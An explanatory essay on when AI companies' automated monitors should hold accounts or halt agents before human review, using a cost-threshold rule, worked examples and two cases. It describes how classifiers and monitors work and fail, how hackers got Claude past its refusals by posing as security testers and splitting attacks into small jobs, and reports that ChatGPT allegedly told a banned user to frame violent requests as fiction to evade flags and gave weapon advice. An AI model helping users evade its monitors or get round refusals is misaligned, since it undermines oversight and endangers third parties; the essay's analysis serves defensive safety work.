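# When automated systems should suspend AI accounts or stop AI agents before a person reviews the case

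## What a monitor can do on its own, and when acting first costs less than waiting

Companies that sell access to large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, forbid some uses, such as writing malware or planning an attack. Their customers send far more text than employees could read, so software monitors do most of the checking. A monitor relies on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that judge whether a request, a reply or a pattern of use breaks a rule. When a classifier flags a case, the company can queue it for an employee to review, or let the monitor immediately block the reply, stop the program or suspend the account. Any of these three steps is an automated action if it takes effect before a person has looked at the case.

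Waiting for a person to review a case can hurt someone, and so can acting before the review. While a case sits in the queue, a thief using the model to steal passwords keeps stealing them. A monitor that acts at once will stop some thieves, but it will also shut out people whose legitimate use it mistakes for misuse (a false positive). Some business customers also have contracts that bar the provider's staff from reading their data, so a human reviewer may not be allowed to look at it. Banks face much the same choice with suspicious card payments, as do social networks with posts, and most of the theory comes from fields like these.

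### From a request to an appeal

When a user asks a chatbot for code that might be malware, the first check happens while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, the company's model. Each looks for one kind of violation, and several can run at once. They have to use little compute because they process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models come with classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it.

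The decision about the account is separate from the decision about the reply. A company can learn little about a person from one odd request, so monitors score an account across many requests and flag it once the score is high enough. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts for businesses, lists what goes into the score: how often and how severely the content triggers the classifiers, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Anthropic uses software to summarise single interactions and then analyse the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose individual messages all look harmless.

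The companies differ in who reviews a flag. At OpenAI, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. At Microsoft, another AI model reviews the flag by default, and an employee may step in when that model isn't confident enough or isn't available. A second model may well catch some of the first one's mistakes, but a suspension that rests on two models agreeing is still an automated action. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the interface that other companies' programs use to reach its Gemini models, says only that employees "may assess" flagged content. None of the four companies gives a figure in these accounts for the review delay, which is the time between a flag and a person's decision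 on it.

The company then notifies the user, usually by email. Microsoft typically lets a customer explain or fix the problem before it suspends anyone, except in severe or recurring cases. Google sends an appeal link with a suspension or closure, and OpenAI puts one in the email that announces a deactivation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" notify users with reasons. A banned user has to log in to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says that answers are taking longer than normal. If the monitor suspended the account by itself, a person may not see the case unless the user appeals.

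### The possible actions, from mildest to most severe

| Action | What a legitimate user loses | How much the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request | Some privacy | Deleting the record undoes it, unless someone has already read it |
| Slow the account down | Time | Lifting the limit restores full speed; the lost hours stay lost |
| Block one reply | One answer | Nearly everything: the user can rephrase or ask again |
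| Fall back to a weaker model | Some quality | Nearly everything: the stronger model can redo the work |
| Pause an agent session | Progress on a task | The run can resume if the system saved its state; half-made changes elsewhere may need repair |
| Hold the account | Access, until the hold ends | Access comes back; missed deadlines and sales do not |
| Ban the account | Access, with no set end | Access comes back only if the provider changes its decision |
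| Report the user to the police | Control over who knows what the user wrote | Almost nothing: the company can send a correction but cannot take the report back |

Logging applies to all users. Google, for instance, keeps prompts and replies for 55 days so that it can look for violations. Some measures go further than logging but stop short of blocking, and the user may never notice them. When a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that the company trained the model to refuse more with users flagged as potentially high risk. These measures do little harm to a wrongly flagged person, but that person has no way to contest them. Users can see a warning, which OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes as a notice and a chance to adjust,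 short of a suspension.

Google first emails business customers to ask about their use, then imposes temporary usage limits, then temporary suspension, and then permanent closure "as a last resort". Companies can also block single replies. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It admits that this gets in the way of harmless users, so it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic also uses a fallback with its Claude Fable 5 model, sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

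Agents need their own stopping rules. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. One continuous run is an agent session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such rules for the company's coding agent. A classifier checks each risky step before it runs. If it blocks a step, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in all, the session stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running with no person to ask, the process ends.

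The classifier's mistakes are tolerable because that first response is mild, and the agent can try another approach after a false positive. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 such calls has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, so a monitor that ended the session at the first block would end more than half of those sessions.

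A hold is a temporary stop that ends by itself or on review, while a ban has no set end. When Anthropic puts an organisation "on hold" for unusual activity, its members see a button to request a review, while banned users get the appeal form. Users banned by Anthropic can still log in to export their data, within limits that depend on the violation, so a ban need not destroy their past work. OpenAI may extend a ban to the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

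OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI says trained people assess the case first. Notifying the police before that review would be hard to defend, because a company can do little about a mistaken report once it has been made.

### The decision rule

Suppose a monitor has flagged an account. Let p be the probability that this really is misuse. Let H be the harm that acting now prevents before a person reviews the case, and let C be what the action costs a legitimate user. If the monitor waits, the expected loss is pH. If it acts, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Acting first costs less when

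pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p(H + C) > C, or

p > C / (C + H).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability of misuse, above which acting at once is expected to do less harm than waiting for review. When H is much larger than C, this probability can be tiny, so it can make sense to stop someone who is probably innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. In the example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, while approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%.

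The formula has existed for some time. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives Elkan's threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative, which is C/(C + H) in different notation. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Pauker and Kassirer independently introduced similar reasoning in medicine.

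Elkan's bank either refuses a payment or lets it go for good, but when a monitor waits, a reviewer may still stop the misuse. H must therefore exclude any harm the reviewer would prevent anyway. If a fraudster would steal $10,000 evenly over thirty days and a reviewer reaches the case after three, H is $1,000. Using the full $10,000 makes the break-even probability far too low. Elkan warns against a similar mistake, measuring different costs from different starting points, and finds it in a widely used set of German loan data. The cost table there lists a cost of 0 for turning away a bad borrower and 1 for turning away a good one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

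### A worked example

If a service has 10 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is malicious (the base rate), it has 1,000 malicious accounts. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 accounts will produce 900 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Only about 8% of the 10,899 flags therefore point to real misuse. This share, the monitor's precision, is the natural first estimate of p.

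At ten minutes a flag, people would need about 1,800 hours to review them all. Ten reviewers working eight-hour days would need 23 working days, and new flags would keep arriving in that time.

Suppose a wrongful hold costs a legitimate user $50. If each malicious account would do $100,000 of damage before a reviewer got to it, the break-even probability is 50/100,050, or 0.05%, far below the 8% chance that a flagged account is malicious. Holding all the flagged accounts at once would cost innocent users about $500,000 and prevent $90 million of harm. If each malicious account would instead do $20 of damage by sending junk mail, the break-even probability is 50/70, or 71%, and the same hold would prevent only $18,000 of harm. With this monitor, holding every flagged account prevents more harm than it causes only if H, the damage each malicious account would do before review, is above about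 $556.

In the $100,000 case the hold is clearly right, even though more than nine in ten of the people it affects have done nothing wrong. This is why it matters so much how quickly the company lets them back in.

A better monitor would help mostly if it flagged fewer innocent accounts. If it caught every malicious account instead of 90% of them, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent accounts instead of 0.1%, precision would rise to 47%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate also limits software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* concludes that because so few users are hackers, acting on every alarm costs too much, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

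Checking each flag a second time can cut false alarms. The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent first runs a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, then applies slower reasoning to whatever the filter caught. The second stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a small test set of 52 real cases. If a second stage for the 10 million accounts cut wrong flags twentyfold and lowered the catch rate from 90% to 80%, it would leave about 800 true flags and 500 false ones, a precision of roughly 62%. Whether that is an improvement again depends on H, since a hundred more malicious accounts would go unnoticed.

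A classifier's score can also mislead. Engineers often train classifiers on data with a far higher share of misuse than real traffic, because otherwise the classifiers would have too few examples to learn from. Elkan proves how to correct for this, provided that malicious and harmless cases each look the same in training as in use. For example, a classifier trained on half malicious and half harmless examples might give a request a 99% probability of misuse, which is odds of 99 to 1. If one request in 10,000 on the service is malicious, the correction divides those odds by 9,999, and the real probability is about 1%. A company that compared the uncorrected 99% with its break-even probability would act on nearly everything.

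Precision is also an average. Some of those 10,899 flags will have a probability of misuse well above 8% and many will be far below it, so they need not be treated alike. With H at $500, the break-even probability is 9.1%, so holding every flagged account would be a slight mistake, but holding the most suspicious few hundred might be well worth it.

### Why a longer delay need not favour acting first

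A slow review team looks like a good reason to let the monitor act. Often it isn't.

Suppose a malicious account does h dollars of harm for each day it stays open, and a legitimate user loses c dollars for each day locked out. With a review delay of D days, H = hD and C = cD, so the break-even probability is cD/(cD + hD). The delay cancels, leaving c/(c + h). A company whose reviewers take a month should therefore act before review on exactly the same flags as a company whose reviewers take an hour. The slower company has more reason to hire reviewers, because a mistake in either direction does a month's worth of damage instead of an hour's.

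*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a model with the same structure, in which a social network removes harmful posts. If nobody is going to review a post, the platform should keep it when it is expected to do more good than harm per period, and remove it otherwise. How long the post would circulate doesn't affect that choice, but it does affect the post's priority for review, because a wrong decision does more damage on a post that people will read for weeks than on one they will forget by the evening.

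The review delay affects the break-even probability when harm and cost grow at different speeds. Harm from AI misuse often comes early. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and a hold can't undo the theft of passwords that have already been copied. Say that the misuse does $5,000 of damage within the first hour and nothing afterwards, while a wrongly held user loses $10 a day. If a person reviews the hold after one day, the break-even probability is 10/5,010, or 0.2%. If review takes sixty days, it is 600/5,600, or 10.7%. At 8%, the flags in the worked example would justify a hold with the one-day review but not with the sixty-day review. So for fast harms, a slow review makes acting first harder to justify, because innocent users lose money every day of the delay while the hold prevents no further harm after the first day.

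A short hold can limit disruption because it ends automatically. It works if something changes in the meantime. For example, the owner of a hijacked account can set a new password, or a person can review what an agent was about to do. If nothing changes, a determined attacker resumes when the hold ends, so the hold only postpones the harm.

A person who spends weeks using a model to plan a crime may do no damage during the first few days. In that case, H is zero for any review completed within those days, so waiting does no harm and a human reviewer should decide. The danger is that the case may sit in the review queue until after the person has finished preparing.

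H should include only the harm that can't be repaired after review, plus the cost of repairing the rest. A bank may be able to claw back a payment, and an engineer may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but once someone has published a company's source code, all of the harm counts. C should be measured the same way, so the $50 in the example should cover what the user has still lost after the company has restored the account.

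If nobody ever reviews a ban, D has no end and C has no upper limit. At $10 a day, the cost to a wrongly banned user passes the $5,000 of prevented harm after about a year and a half, and after ten years the break-even probability is 88%. Many people would have moved to a rival product long before then, which slows the growth of C but doesn't reverse it. Moving is harder for a business that has built its own product on the model. In *Production outage 5 000 users impacted*, a post on a Google customer forum, a developer wrote that a mistaken flag over access keys had suspended a project and cut off more than 5,000 users. This is only one side's account, and the developer wanted the case escalated. If the outage cost those users $1 each, C was a hundred times the $50 assumed above, and the break-even probability for a $100,000 harm would rise from 0.05% to nearly 5%.

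### Choosing among several actions

The rule so far compares one action with waiting, but a monitor can choose among several actions. Each prevents a different amount of harm, H, if the suspicion is right and causes a different amount, C, if it is wrong. The sensible choice is the action with the largest pH − (1 − p)C.

Suppose that a hold prevents $500 of harm and costs an innocent user $50, and that a fallback to a weaker model prevents $300 and costs $1. If p is the probability that the user is causing harm, the fallback is better than doing nothing once p passes 0.33%, and the hold is better than doing nothing once p passes 9.1%. But the hold prevents only $200 more harm than the fallback and costs $49 more, so it is the better choice only when p is above 49/249, or about 20%. At a p of 15%, a company that compared the hold only with waiting would choose the hold, even though the fallback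 is better. A company with more cheap, reversible options should therefore require a higher probability before it locks anyone out.

This is one reason to be wary of comparing "automated action" with "human review" as if each were a single thing. A one-in-a-hundred suspicion can be enough to justify interrupting a reply, but it almost never justifies banning a customer unless the ban prevents something terrible that no milder step would.

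### How good is the review that everyone is waiting for?

So far we have assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and had them decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Partway through, one of the requests was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also got worse as they handled more requests, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

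This result is weak evidence about the staff who review flagged accounts. The testers were in the middle of another job, and nearly everything they saw was harmless, while a trained reviewer sits down to judge one flagged case at a time. But that reviewer also sees mostly false alarms, eleven for every real one in the worked example, so their attention probably sags too. Anthropic also reports only how many dangerous commands each side caught in the experiment, and doesn't compare how many harmless ones each would have stopped.

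If a reviewer would misjudge a case in the same way whether or not the account is already on hold, the mistake does the same damage either way and doesn't affect the decision rule. But it does undermine the idea that review limits C, because a person who approves 97% of the monitor's proposals won't release many wrongly held users.

Another body of research, called "learning to defer", studies systems that decide some cases and pass the rest to people. It assumes that people bring something the machine lacks. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), for example, considers experts who have information that privacy rules keep from the model. But when an AI company serves business customers, its classifier may read text that its employees are not allowed to read.

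Most early models in this field assign a fixed penalty to each deferral and leave out the queue for review. Lykouris and Weng cite a Facebook figure of 60 billion posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They criticise the usual practice of removing every post that scores above one fixed threshold, keeping every post below a lower one, and sending the rest to people. When posts surge, this sends reviewers more than they can handle, and when volume falls, reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds. They propose sending a post to review when the expected loss from deciding without review, over the post's whole lifetime, outweighs the congestion it adds for other posts.

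*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a limited pool of experts. The model should hand over a question only if the expected loss from its own error outweighs the expert's time plus the extra waiting for later questions. The threshold therefore rises with the backlog, so when experts are busy, the model keeps some doubtful questions that it would otherwise hand over. In an experiment with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference as long as the experts cleared each question before the next one came, but it became essential once they fell behind.

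*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) distinguishes balancing reviewers' work over a month from balancing it every day. A team with 1,800 review hours this month can still have too few reviewers available during a burst of attacks on a Tuesday night. If a monitor has already put the flagged accounts on hold, the order in which people review them also matters. A business with 5,000 users waiting should probably come before a hobbyist, because the harm from keeping its account on hold (C) is growing faster.

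The choice of which cases go into the queue also affects what the company learns, because in both models the system gets feedback only on cases that people reviewed. Saketos and colleagues show that a system that becomes confident too early about some kind of case stops sending it to experts, and so never receives the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore assumes the worst about its own accuracy until it has enough reviews. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve one place in the queue for posts whose reviews would be informative.

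An AI company should therefore have people check a random sample of automated actions, including uncontested ones, and some of the traffic that raised no flag. Appeals can't replace these checks, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those who lost their accounts. Anthropic publishes how many appeals against its bans succeed, but that doesn't show what share of all its bans were wrong.

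### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the number of attackers as fixed. If people know that the monitor will cut them off within seconds, some won't try, and the action prevents more harm than the H of the accounts it stops. Deterrence also lowers the monitor's precision, so a company that looked only at precision might conclude that its monitor was failing. If deterrence halved the malicious accounts in the worked example to 500, precision would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%, because the monitor would still flag nearly as many innocent people as before.

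Attackers will adapt. An attacker who is blocked instantly learns which wording the classifier catches, and may find a way past it within a few dozen attempts. The attacker learns much less if the system logs the attempts silently and bans the account a week later. Banned attackers can also open new accounts. If half of them are back within the hour, a ban prevents little more than half the harm it seems to, and its break-even probability nearly doubles when H is large compared with C. Elkan's correction for base rates also assumes that malicious cases keep looking the way they did in the training data, which is no longer true once attackers adapt.

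Wrong flags also fall unevenly across users. Suppose a tenth of legitimate users, such as security researchers or people writing in a language the classifier handles badly, have a 0.55% chance of a wrong flag, and everyone else has a 0.05% chance. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but that tenth receives 55% of the wrong flags. If misuse is equally common in both groups, a flag is correct 1.6% of the time in the smaller group and 15% of the time in the larger one. With H at $600, the break-even probability is 7.7%. The overall precision of 8.3% is above that, so a company that looked only at the average would hold every flagged account, even though holds in the smaller group would do far more damage than they prevent.

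Finally, someone has to express H and C in the same unit. Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money, and the arithmetic works with any common measure. Agreeing on a measure is easy enough for a lost afternoon and a fraudulent payment, but much harder for a death, or for the experience of an innocent person whom a company has reported as a possible killer.

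Large values of H are also a problem because they can justify almost any action. In the worked example, once H passes about $500,000, the base rate of 1 in 10,000 exceeds the break-even probability, and the rule favours holding all 10 million accounts even if none has been flagged. No company would do that, and one good reason is that H is an average over the malicious accounts, most of which will never do damage on that scale, and counts only harm that the hold would prevent. A company that wants to act on very weak suspicion because the possible harm is so great needs to show how the flagged person could have caused it in the hours or days before a reviewer reached the case, and why a milder action wouldn't have stopped it.

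## Two misuse cases in which people decided: an espionage campaign and a mass shooting

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. The company named the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's investigators spent ten days determining the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as they identified them.

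Five months later, an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had already banned killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. People made the main decisions in both cases, but they had much less time to act in the espionage case. The hackers could steal a database within hours, while the shooting came eight months after OpenAI's monitor flagged the account.

### How the espionage campaign worked

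The hackers chose each target themselves. They had built software that split an attack into small jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with break-ins, so the hackers told it they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Each job looked legitimate by itself, so the attack would also have been hard to detect with a classifier that judged one request at a time. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

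Claude first mapped each target's computer systems and looked for a weakness. It then wrote code to exploit the weakness and, once a human operator approved, used the code to get in. Inside, it collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on one system after another. It copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, it created a new user account as a back door. It kept detailed notes so that another operator could take over.

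Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of this work. According to its web post on the campaign, people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, such as whether to move from scanning to attacking and which data to take. The post first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". Even at a few requests per second, a person could not approve each one.

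Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. These errors must have complicated the investigation too, because a log in which Claude reports a theft doesn't prove that one took place.

### What an immediate halt would have saved

Anthropic reports that Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and use it to get in, and an operator spent another two to ten minutes. Claude then took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent another five to twenty minutes. The two stages together took about three to ten and a half hours, not counting the time Claude needed to move from one system to another. An account that stayed open for one more day could therefore have carried out a complete theft.

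Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much harm an immediate halt would have prevented, because the company doesn't say when it banned each account during the ten days, when the successful break-ins happened, or how long the campaign had been running before anyone noticed. If most of the theft came before the first flag, H (the harm that acting before review prevents) was small.

A halt also can't remove a back door already installed in a victim's systems. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers passed their access on to other teams once they had the data they wanted, and those teams could go on spying without Claude. Those victims needed a warning, and Anthropic had to identify them before it could send one.

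Real security testers are the people most likely to be hurt by a false positive here, because they do for their clients what the hackers pretended to be doing. If a one-day hold costs a testing firm $2,000 and a break-in does $1 million of damage that day, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%. Even a weak suspicion therefore justifies a hold. It doesn't justify a ban, because a reviewer can use that day to ask the firm who its client is.

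### The case for watching before acting

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team usually detects misuse, investigates it, attributes it, and only then bans accounts. Investigating first makes sense because a ban alerts attackers, who may have other accounts that the company hasn't found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake news for rural Bangladesh, so banning one account would hardly have slowed him down.

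An investigation can also show that a minor case is part of something larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how staff started with some AI-written social media posts and found a fake think tank, a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia.

The decision rule can take this into account. Let V be the harm that the company could prevent by watching a real attacker for longer, and that it can no longer prevent once it has acted. Acting now then costs (1 − p)C + pV, and waiting costs pH as before, so acting first is better when

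p > C / (C + H − V).

If V is larger than H, watching is better even when the company is certain of the misuse.

Suppose an attacker does $100,000 of damage a day through ten accounts, and the company has found one of them. If staff watch that account for two days, they find the other nine and ban all ten after $200,000 in damage. If they ban the first account immediately, the attacker moves its work to the other nine. Without that account's activity to follow, staff need five days to find the rest, and the damage reaches $500,000.

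The example assumes that banning one account would make the other nine harder to find. Staff can still read a banned account's stored conversations, and if those lead to the other accounts just as quickly, the ban doesn't hinder the investigation. Leaving the account active to watch it is worth the risk only when the attacker's next steps would reveal something that the stored records don't.

Waiting can also harm others, such as an organisation that loses its customer data while investigators watch and never agreed to that risk. The AI company also isn't a neutral judge of V, since what it learns improves its own detection systems and makes for an impressive public report. Anthropic seems to have taken a middle course with GTG-1002 by banning accounts during the investigation instead of waiting until it understood the whole operation.

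Watching an account instead of suspending it is easiest to defend when the harm builds slowly. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French advertising agency that published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little response from real readers. Another week of publishing would have harmed few people, whereas GTG-1002 could have stolen several more databases in that time. The agency's sites also put out nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, which helped to expose the network.

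### Hours to break in, weeks on a stolen key

The 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like, but the report gives timings for several of them. ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it.

| What the attackers did | How long it took |
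|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| A suspected affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies | About 4 days |
| Suspected affiliates attacked other organisations with one stolen API key | About 3 weeks |
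| A French-speaking activist ran a campaign against political parties and media on stolen API keys | A month |

A reviewer who took a week to reach a flag would have been too late for the first three. In the longer campaigns, even a late halt could have prevented some of the harm. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. If those break-ins came at an even pace, cutting off the stolen keys after three days would have spared about a dozen victims, provided the activist couldn't find new keys. That is a big assumption, because the activist had built a scanner to look for exposed keys and software to rotate between them.

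For these cyber operations, Anthropic doesn't say how much time passed between the first flag and the ban. A month of activity on stolen keys could mean that the monitors missed it, that a flag sat in a queue, or that investigators were watching. Some cases don't start with a monitor. Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic from an outside group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company. In separate research on attackers' methods, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says that a combination of automated safeguards and human investigators found them.

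The decision rule left out stolen API keys, which work like passwords that let a customer's software use the model. When a thief uses one, the traffic appears to come from the customer, and the activist deliberately mixed attack traffic with the owner's own. The monitor can therefore correctly detect misuse on an account that belongs to an innocent business. That business loses C if the account is suspended, whether or not the monitor is right, so suspending it before review is worthwhile only when pH > C. If suspension would do the business as much harm as the thief would do, it isn't worthwhile even when the misuse is certain. Cancelling only the stolen key is usually better, because it stops the thief's use of the account and the business only has to install a new key.

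### The account that OpenAI banned before the shooting

On 10 February 2026, the attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the town's secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's part in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account that month but didn't tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

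Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some of the safety staff wanted to notify the police.

Victims and their families have since sued. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes thirty new complaints, which allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. The plaintiffs say the public relations and policy team overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part and says the investigators report to him. Both sides agree that people made the decision, but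 it remains unclear whether those best placed to judge the threat had the final say.

A faster ban would have made little difference. The account was flagged and banned in June 2025, more than seven months before the attack, so an automatic ban would have come a few weeks sooner at most. H for acting before review was close to zero, and OpenAI was right to let people look first. If the reviewers made a mistake, it was in how they judged the case, and automating the ban wouldn't have corrected it.

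### The second account

The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary says the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Most of what is known about that account comes from Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones who has read large parts of the conversations. According to Follman, as Vennavally-Rao relays it, the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained what had triggered the flag and suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another flag. It sometimes refused violent requests, but the user got round the refusals by repeating or slightly rewording the requests. The last conversations, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings. Joveski (2026),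 in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, also relays an allegation that the chatbot advised the attacker on assembling and using weapon accessories.

Cutting off the GTG-1002 hackers' access to Claude would have stopped at least the part of the campaign that Claude carried out. A ban could not have taken away the shooter's guns. But if the reports are accurate, ChatGPT gave her practical help, and blocking those replies might have made her preparation harder, so the two cases differ less than they first appear to. This does not establish that the shooting depended on the chatbot's advice.

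Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and the company has declined to answer. Either the systems flagged it and the warning never reached the reviewers, or the classifiers missed months of violent conversation by someone staff had already banned for similar conversations.

Automated action makes sense against banned users who return, even though the danger develops slowly. A person has already reviewed the evidence and decided on a ban, so software that closes the second account is only enforcing that decision. The software may match the wrong person, for example when family members share a computer or a payment card, so the company should be able to reopen a wrongly matched account quickly. A match after a ban for violence should also go back to a human reviewer, because the person's return is new evidence.

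### Reporting a user to the police

OpenAI says it has changed how it decides whether to report an account. According to O'Leary, mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and under the new criteria the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the thresholds its automated systems use for violent activity.

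In its April 2026 account of how it handles threats of violence, OpenAI says that staff investigate a small number of serious cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. The test for telling the police is still an "imminent and credible" risk, nearly the same wording as the test that the 2025 case did not meet. But a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find such a risk. This is sensible, because someone planning a shooting has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. It also leaves more room for reviewers to make mistakes, either by reporting harmless users or by failing to report dangerous ones.

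O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so it began before the attack. Her letter doesn't mention OpenAI rechecking accounts it had already banned. A company that loosens its criteria should recheck its old cases, since some of those people may still be preparing an attack. Software can search the stored records even if a person decides whether to call the police.

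Looser criteria also mean more reports about harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them will carry out an attack. Reviewers correctly report 40 of them and wrongly report one in 100,000 of the other users. The police receive 5,040 reports, of which 5,000 are about people who were not going to carry out an attack. The police may also be unable to prevent some of the attacks reported to them. If they stop a quarter of the 40, the company has reported 500 innocent people for each attack prevented.

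Many people would accept 500 phone calls from a police officer to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 500 visits by armed police to people who had been writing crime fiction or describing their darkest thoughts to a chatbot. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on what the police do with a report, which an AI company doesn't control. If users come to expect reports, some will also stop talking about violent thoughts, including people the chatbot might have steered towards help.

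An error rate of one in 100,000 is optimistic for reviewers, and a monitor that reported users by itself would make far more errors. At the rate of wrong flags in the first worked example, it would report half a million innocent people. Waiting for a person to review the case is harder to defend for conversations like those on the day of the attack, because a flag that waited overnight would have been useless. Even then, the monitor can move the case to the top of the queue and alert a reviewer, with someone on duty at all hours.

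That requires enough reviewers. OpenAI has described the staff who review plans to harm others as a "small team", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing conversations among millions of messages. If that's right, broadening the criteria without adding staff could lengthen the queue and delay urgent cases.

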